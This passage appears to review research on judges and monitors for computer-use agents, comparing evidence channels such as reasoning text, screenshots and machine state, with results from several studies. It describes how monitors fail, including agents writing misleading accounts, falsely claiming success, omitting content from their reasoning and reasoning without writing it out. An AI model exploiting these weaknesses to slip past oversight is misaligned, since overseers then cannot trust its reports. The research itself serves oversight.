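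The test also included only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, as the Llama judge in Mohammadi's experiment nearly did on faulty runs. The reasoning may have helped the monitors recognise harm or made them more likely to flag any run.

The experimenters also had a model summarise individual interactions in the run, then combine the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. This improved detection by up to 13%, with the larger gain for the Claude 4 Sonnet monitor. They illustrated the gain with runs by only one agent, where 13% is between five and seven tasks. The improvement fits the idea that harm spread over many steps is easier to recognise from an overview. However, a report on a whole run comes too late to stop a harmful step within it, and the missing false alarm rate matters here too.

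### The record of the run and the state of the computer

For OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, people labelled 150 runs by a computer-use agent and found harm in 61 of them. The runs cover deliberate misuse by the user, instructions hidden in files or web pages, and the agent's own mistakes. The benchmark's automated judge reads the agent's reasoning at every step and a caption of the final screen. Using GPT-4.1, the judge caught 39 of the 61 harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the 89 harmless ones.

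Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, judged these runs again using three judges with different inputs. One received the record of the run. Another received no record but could inspect the computer afterwards with read-only tools, for example to see which files had changed. The third had both the record and the tools.

| Model | Input | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
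|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Record | 41 of 61 | 6 of 89 |
| DeepSeek | Computer's state | 39 of 61 | 14 of 86 |
| DeepSeek | Both | 42 of 61 | 14 of 89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Record | 20 of 30 | 2 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | Computer's state | 18 of 30 | 7 of 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both | 23 of 30 | 6 of 43 |

With both inputs, DeepSeek caught one more harmful run than with the record alone but raised eight more false alarms, and its d′ fell from 1.9 to 1.5. The extra input may have degraded its judgment, but the two judges also followed different procedures. The judge with only the record gave its verdict in a single step, while the one with both inputs could investigate first. The difference in accuracy could also be due to chance (p = 0.12). Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because the people who labelled the runs worked from the record and could have missed harm visible only on the computer.

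Comparing the judges with and without the record isolates its effect better, because both used tools. When given the record as well as the computer's state, GPT-4.1 caught five more harmful runs and raised one fewer false alarm, while DeepSeek caught three more and raised the same number of false alarms. These differences are also too small to rule out chance, but they give no sign that the record made the judges worse.

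Inspecting the computer helped far more in two other environments. In one, agents worked with files through a terminal, and the DeepSeek judge caught 30 of 44 harmful runs from the record alone and 40 of 43 when it could also inspect the computer. In the other, agents used a browser, and the figures were 5 of 22 and 20 of 22. Setia and colleagues point out that a reader can tell what a terminal command does from its text, which isn't true of a click. In some OS-Harm runs, by contrast, the harm was in what the agent had agreed to do and left no lasting change, so only the record could reveal it.

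On the OS-Harm runs, the judge with both inputs also looked up evidence less often, an average of 7.4 times per run compared with 18.5 for the judge without the record. It seems to have relied on the record in place of some of its own checking. This resembles the theoretical case in which an added channel makes a judge worse at reading the others, although the judge with both inputs still caught slightly more harm.

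### How much reasoning text is worth

An agent's reasoning can reveal a purpose that its actions leave unclear. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring reasoning text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Real incidents offer some support for this. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of the independent AI evaluator METR notes that recent cases of misbehaviour were easier to notice because they left much evidence in reasoning text and logs.

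The argument against relying on the channel is that the agent writes it. Rein recommends treating an agent's reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, since a record is useful against a hostile agent only if the agent cannot corrupt it. A monitor that trusts them could accept a false account, as some of the judges of completed tasks did. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A misleading account does less damage when the actions or the state of the computer reveal the harm.

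An agent's reasoning text could lower a monitor's detection rate even if the text contained nothing false. Suppose that alarming text appears in 60% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. If a run contains no alarming text, the monitor should multiply the odds of harm by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. Now suppose that a newer agent writes alarming text in only 10% of its harmful runs and still 1% of its harmless ones. The monitor should then multiply the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.9. If it still uses 0.4, it will underestimate the odds of harm and may pass a run that it would have flagged from the actions alone.

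Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called reasoning text a promising but imperfect source of evidence that might prove fragile. By December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), added that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

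One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the text it does write can be accurate and still omit what a monitor needs.

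Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning text, and took this as good news for monitoring. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's later tests found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do when instructed, and there are no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use.

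OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes both changes to how developers build models. Better text prediction in base models and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. A model can gain more control over what it writes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, and through training on text from other models. Further training may not always have this effect, since OpenAI found in March that control quickly decreased with more training after the base model. In the November study, OpenAI describes the two abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but expects reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

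Developers may be able to counteract some of this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to write text that merely looks harmless. It improved monitoring in all three of the deliberately altered models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. These tests do not establish that the method would keep pace with changes in the most capable models.

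### Evidence that an added channel lowers detection

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, five of the 36 pairings of agent and monitor had a higher detection rate without the reasoning and the instruction. In four of the five, the monitor flagged the same number of runs in both conditions, and the rates differed only because the experimenters left one refused task out when calculating the rate without the extra inputs. In the fifth, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet monitor flagged 30 of Mistral Large 2's runs with the extra inputs and 34 without them. The paper gives an example of how such a loss can happen, in which a monitor with the reasoning mistook a deliberately damaging task for a legitimate test.

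Setia and colleagues state that their judge with both inputs missed more harm than the one that only inspected the computer. Their counts support this only in the browser environment, where the difference was a single run.

There is better evidence of channels that add little. In October 2026, Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov (2026), in *Control OSWorld*, found that visible text was more useful to a monitor than screenshots, which added little once the text was present. The small difference that reasoning made for the agents that rarely refused is another example. **By contrast, the direct evidence that an added channel makes a monitor miss more harm comes from a handful of runs.**

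That does not make extra channels safe to add. An added channel seems most likely to reduce detection when agents write their reasoning with a monitor in mind, and neither *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* nor OS-Harm was designed to test such agents. An added channel can also cause false alarms. When DeepSeek could also inspect the computer, it caught one more harmful run, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 14 among 89 harmless runs. Where harm is rare, the added false alarms would far outnumber the extra harmful runs caught.

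## Ways of combining channels that reduce the harm

Judges tend to agree with human labels more often when they select evidence and check the agent's claims against it than when they receive the whole record at once. But most published comparisons change several parts of a judge together, so they rarely show which change helped. Developers still have to test whether a particular channel helps a particular judge.

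### Selecting screenshots

WebVoyager's evaluator reads up to the last 30 screenshots of a run. Xue, Qi and colleagues designed WebJudge (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025) partly because long runs produced more images than the model could use well.

WebJudge first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating of the restaurant a user wants. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance. Finally, it judges the run from the key points, the action history and the screenshots that met a threshold score. *FocusMem* (2026) reports that the official version keeps up to fifty screenshots with a score of 3 or more.

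Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with two earlier judges that used the same underlying models. The table gives each judge's agreement with human labels, averaged over the five web agents that all three judges assessed.

| Judge | Screenshots it reads | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | The final one | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | All, up to a limit | 73.9% | 78.7% |
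| WebJudge | The most relevant | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The judge with all the screenshots did slightly worse than the one with only the last. The three judges also differ in other ways, since WebVoyager's evaluator lacks the action history and only WebJudge leaves out the final answer. Long runs provide better evidence for selection. Agreement declined with run length for both earlier judges but stayed fairly high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps. However, *AgentHorizon* reports mixed results, so selection does not help every model.

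### Selecting evidence for each requirement

WebJudge selects screenshots for the task as a whole, so it could miss one that matters for a single requirement. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, selects them for each requirement separately. Its main steps are:

1. Write a *rubric*, or checklist of criteria, from the task alone. For the hotel booking, one criterion would be that the room is booked for 30 March.
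2. Score the rubric from the text of the agent's actions, without screenshots.
3. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keep the best few for each.
4. Extract what each of these screenshots shows about its criterion, and drop any criterion whose condition never arose, such as what to do if the hotel is full.
5. Score the rubric again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
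6. Look for side effects the user did not request, such as an extra item in a shopping basket.
7. Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rosset and colleagues score the rubric twice, first without the screenshots and then with them, because a model that has the screenshots may use them to support a claim the agent made without any basis. A difference between the two scores marks a claim for closer inspection. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page the agent had read gave 2.8%. In the hotel run, the first pass might accept the agent's date, and the second could correct it from the calendar image.

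Rosset and colleagues reran both older judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own verifier uses. The table shows the results on two sets of labelled runs. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the labels, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge, with GPT-5.2 | Runs | Bad runs accepted | Good runs rejected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | 140 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
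| WebJudge | 140 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | 140 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| WebVoyager's evaluator | 106 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | 106 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

A newer model therefore does not explain the Universal Verifier's advantage. Strictness alone does not explain it either, since the verifier's d′ on the 106 runs is 1.9, compared with 1.5 for WebVoyager's evaluator and 1.2 for WebJudge.

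However, both sets of runs favour the Universal Verifier. Its designer used the 140 runs to measure progress through 32 rounds of development, so the design may fit them unusually well. The annotators settled their labels for the other 106 after reading its verdict and reasons. Their earlier, independent labels agreed with it much less (κ of 0.39), and it rejected 62% of the runs they had initially labelled successful.

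Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had given credit for a run in which the agent found a list of maps but never passed it on to the user. But a persuasive explanation can also sway people, and the annotators did not read the other two judges' explanations.

The very low false positive rate also depends on the model. When GPT-4o was the only model used, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the bad runs in the set of 140. It is also unclear how much the choice of screenshots contributed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in κ during development.

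### Stating the requirements first

Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and the model tended to invent criteria that matched what the agent had done. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) examines the wider tendency of judges to approve flawed runs, which the paper calls *agreement bias*. Some judges caught only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs, and majority voting did little to reduce it.

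*Self-grounded verification* keeps every channel but has the judge set its standard before the agent's account can influence it. The judge first receives only the task and the initial screenshot, and describes what success would require. It then reads the run and judges it against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. A lenient judge can gain on both measures just by becoming stricter, so these figures do not establish that the judge became better at telling successes from failures.

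### Separating observations from assertions

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) implements the distinction between evidence and claims in software. Its verifier also writes a list of requirements, then uses tools to look for evidence on each. Every finding must cite a real tool call. The program that runs the tools labels the result *attested* if it is an observation of the computer's state and *asserted* if it records what the agent intended or claimed.

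File contents, database entries and screenshots taken after an action count as attested. The agent's reasoning and final message count as asserted, as does a screenshot taken before the action being checked, so that the verifier doesn't treat an old screen as proof of a later result.

The verifier can use an assertion to decide where to look, but can't confirm a requirement from an assertion alone. On a live machine, it needs one observation of something stored, such as a saved file, to confirm a requirement, and two separate checks to refute one. It returns "success" if it confirms every mandatory requirement, returns "fail" if it refutes any, and otherwise abstains.

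On the hotel run, the agent's reasoning and its final message would both count as assertions, so repeating the date in both could never confirm it. The rule prevents double counting without requiring an estimate of how closely the two are related. It is cruder than the optimal weights from the theory because the agent's account can never confirm anything, even when it is reliable.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA in three live environments against a judge that used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but received only the final screenshot. Abstentions count as rejections in the acceptance rates.

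| Environment | Judge | Bad runs accepted | Good runs accepted | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Final screenshot | 15.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Final screenshot | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Final screenshot | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
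| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

On OSWorld, VeriCUA halved the false positive rate and lost 3.7 points of recall. d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.6, so the gain did not come only from a stricter threshold. The true false positive rate may be lower, because Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of the 28 failed runs VeriCUA accepted were successes that OSWorld's checker had wrongly marked as failures. But VeriCUA could also read files and databases that the other judge could not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

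On recorded runs, VeriCUA cannot inspect a live machine and falls back on an ordinary one-step judgment when the evidence is inconclusive. Its balanced accuracy on 1,019 human-labelled recordings was 86.3%, below the 88.2% of a simple judge that used the same model and a single call. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA kept a smaller advantage, 68.3% to 65.2%.

### Adding a channel to VeriCUA

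Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on 74 phone runs with different inputs but the same rules for combining evidence. When it could inspect only the screen, it accepted 19 of the 33 good runs and 3 of the 41 bad ones. When it could also inspect the stored data, it accepted 29 good runs and still only 3 bad ones.

The accessibility tree made less difference. The table shows results on recorded web runs. "Decided" means that VeriCUA reached a verdict without falling back on the one-step judgment.

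| Input | Accuracy | Decided | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots + tree | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Tree | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

Adding the tree to screenshots more than doubled the share of runs that VeriCUA could decide from the evidence, but did not make the verdicts more accurate overall. Adding screenshots to the tree raised accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered the share of runs it could decide by ten points. The accuracy gain may be due to chance, since these figures seem to come from a subset of the 715 web runs.

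Adding screenshots to the tree did little harm even to three ordinary judges that did not use VeriCUA's rules. Across all 715 runs, two of them gained 0.2 and 1.0 points of accuracy, and the third lost 1.9.

In another test, Sun and colleagues examined whether adding a different kind of evidence helps more than checking the same kind again. They applied VeriCUA several times to each phone run. Some passes used only code and structured data, while others could also use images. For the same number of passes, including a visual pass increased both agreement with the labels and the share of runs decided. With three non-visual passes and one visual pass, both figures reached 87%.

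This fits the theory, because repeated passes over the same evidence probably share many errors. However, the test used difficult runs, such as those where an agent had falsely claimed success or versions of VeriCUA had disagreed, so the gain on ordinary runs would probably be smaller.

VeriCUA ignored passes that abstained, and abstained itself if two passes reached opposite verdicts. This rule wrongly rejected fewer good runs than a majority vote that counted abstentions as failures.

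### Rewriting the agent's account

Whether an agent's text helps a judge may depend on which agent wrote it. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, compared two judges that read up to 15 screenshots from each of 361 desktop runs. One also received the agent's text and full action history. This extra input raised accuracy from 83.7% to 84.7% when the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lowered it from 86.7% to 85.3% when the agent was the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

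Each change amounts to about four or five runs, so either could be due to chance. The pattern was the same on 116 phone tasks, but the changes there were only one or two runs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the weaker agent's reasoning contained more false statements.

Their own verifier, VAGEN, replaces the agent's reasoning with a summary of what appeared on the screen and what the agent did, omitting the agent's plans. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for the weaker agent and 0.3 for the stronger one. The summary is not a complete safeguard, because the summarising model works from the agent's text. If the agent wrongly writes that 30 March is selected, the summary could repeat the error as fact.

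VAGEN also checks the sources that take the least effort first. It starts with the final screenshot and the summary, looks at earlier screenshots if it needs them, and inspects the live computer only if the result is still unclear. It used about 12 images per run, compared with 14 for the screenshot-only judge. Its accuracy against human labels was 92.9% on the stronger agent's runs and 93.4% on the weaker agent's.

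### Checking the program's state

A developer who controls the software may not need a model to interpret screenshots. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 desktop tasks with programs that check the result directly, for example by reading spreadsheet cells. On 120 completed tasks, these checks agreed with human verdicts 113 times, while a model judge that used the same checklists and could request extra screenshots agreed 95 times. Some of the mistakes the judge missed were tiny on the screen, such as two entries typed into one cell instead of two adjacent ones.

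The checks needed correction first. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 practice tasks and compared the results with a model's assessment. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty checks and repaired 68 of them. On the 120 tasks, the repairs raised agreement with people from 85.2% to about 94%. Unrepaired checks can be much less reliable. In the VeriCUA study, scripts that a model wrote for each task and ran once accepted 25.9% of bad OSWorld runs, almost as many as the judge that saw only the final screenshot.

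The choice of tasks also favoured the checks, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with results that programs could not fully assess, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. Developers can inspect a test computer, but many real tasks take place on other companies' systems, such as a hotel's booking database, which developers usually can't query.

### Fitting a weight to each channel

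A developer can score each channel separately and learn from labelled runs how much each score should count, instead of asking one model to weigh everything. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) uses such runs to estimate a likelihood ratio for each channel's result, then adds the logarithms of these ratios to the prior log-odds of success.

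Adding correlated scores counts the information they share more than once. With ten equally informative scores and a correlation of 0.5, the evidence can seem 5.5 times as strong as it is. To correct for this, one version of the method rescales the evidence accumulated over earlier steps, and it ranked runs worse without the rescaling.

They tested the method in 15 environments. It mostly kept its ability to rank runs when the agent's model, its software or the dataset changed within the same type of task, whereas logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights, got much worse. Moving the method to a very different type of task required about 10 to 15 new labelled runs. The experiment supports the general method, but its channels were tool results and measures of the agent's uncertainty rather than screenshots and text.

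### Testing a channel before adding it

This invented example shows how a developer could test a new channel. The developer has 1,000 labelled runs, half of them successful, and a judge that scores each run. The possible channels are screenshots, the accessibility tree and the agent's reasoning text.

The developer scores the judge on every combination of channels, which means seven combinations for three channels and 31 for five. The developer sets a separate threshold for each combination so that the judge accepts 50 of the 500 bad runs. If the false positive rates differed, a combination that only made the judge more lenient could seem better.

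| Input | Good runs accepted (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Screenshots | 350 |
| Tree | 300 |
| Reasoning | 200 |
| Screenshots + tree | 380 |
| Screenshots + reasoning | 395 |
| Tree + reasoning | 345 |
| All three | 400 |

Adding reasoning to screenshots gains 45 good runs without letting through any more bad ones. Adding the tree as well gains only five more good runs, so the developer might leave it out.

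Examining conflicts between channels separately can reduce the harm. Suppose that in 100 of the runs the agent claims success in its reasoning but a screenshot contradicts the claim, and that 80 of these runs failed.

| | Screenshots | Screenshots + reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts: good runs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Conflicts: bad runs accepted (of 80) | 8 | 32 |
| Other runs: good runs accepted (of 480) | 340 | 379 |
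| Other runs: bad runs accepted (of 420) | 42 | 18 |
| Accuracy on conflicts | 82.0% | 64.0% |
| Accuracy on other runs | 79.8% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on all runs | 80.0% | 84.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by 4.5 points, but the judge now accepts four times as many failed runs in which the agent's account is wrong. The reasoning text raises accuracy by 7 points on ordinary runs and lowers it by 18 on conflicts, so it would lower overall accuracy if conflicts made up more than 28% of runs. Conflicts could become that common if developers trained an agent with this judge and the agent learned to write more convincing accounts.

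The developer could keep most of the benefit by using the judge's screenshot-only verdict whenever the two channels conflict. The judge would then accept 389 good runs and 26 bad ones, for an accuracy of 86.3%. This works only if the judge can detect conflicts without knowing the correct answer, for instance by comparing its verdicts from each channel alone.

**The comparison needs enough conflicts.** A random sample of 100 runs would contain only about eight failures of this kind, and if the number accepted rose from one to three, the change could easily be chance. The developer can create more conflicts by introducing faults into clean runs, as Mohammadi did, and then weight the results by how often such conflicts occur in practice. The developer should also test the chosen combination and threshold on new runs, because the best of seven results is partly luck.

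**The test is worth repeating when a model changes.** A stronger model does not always make a better judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one checklist-based judge's balanced accuracy on the hardest recordings fell from 62.5% to 58.4%. The results with UI-TARS and Claude suggest that the test is also worth repeating when the agent changes.

### The costs of more careful judging

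The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots. WebJudge would make about 49, and WebVoyager's evaluator would make one. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to score the screenshots for WebJudge, which left only two calls to a larger model. This version agreed with people 87.0% of the time, slightly more than the original. VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per run on the 1,019 human-labelled recordings, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

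This drawback may be worth accepting if the verdicts are used to train an agent. UI-TARS had a 22.4% success rate on desktop tasks before Cui and colleagues trained it with rewards from several judges. VAGEN's rewards raised the rate to 34.3%, and the next best judge's rewards raised it to 30.5%.

Stricter judges also reject some successful runs. The Universal Verifier rejected about a third of them in both test sets. That matters little to a developer with plenty of training data, but it would make an agent's measured success rate too low.

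VeriCUA left about 80 of the 361 OSWorld runs undecided. A developer can send such runs to a person or drop them. Dropping them could bias the remaining data towards simple tasks, because VeriCUA accepted fewer good runs as the number of requirements grew. Abstaining is less practical for a monitor. Without a verdict on a pending payment, for example, the system still has to let the payment through or hold it until someone checks it.
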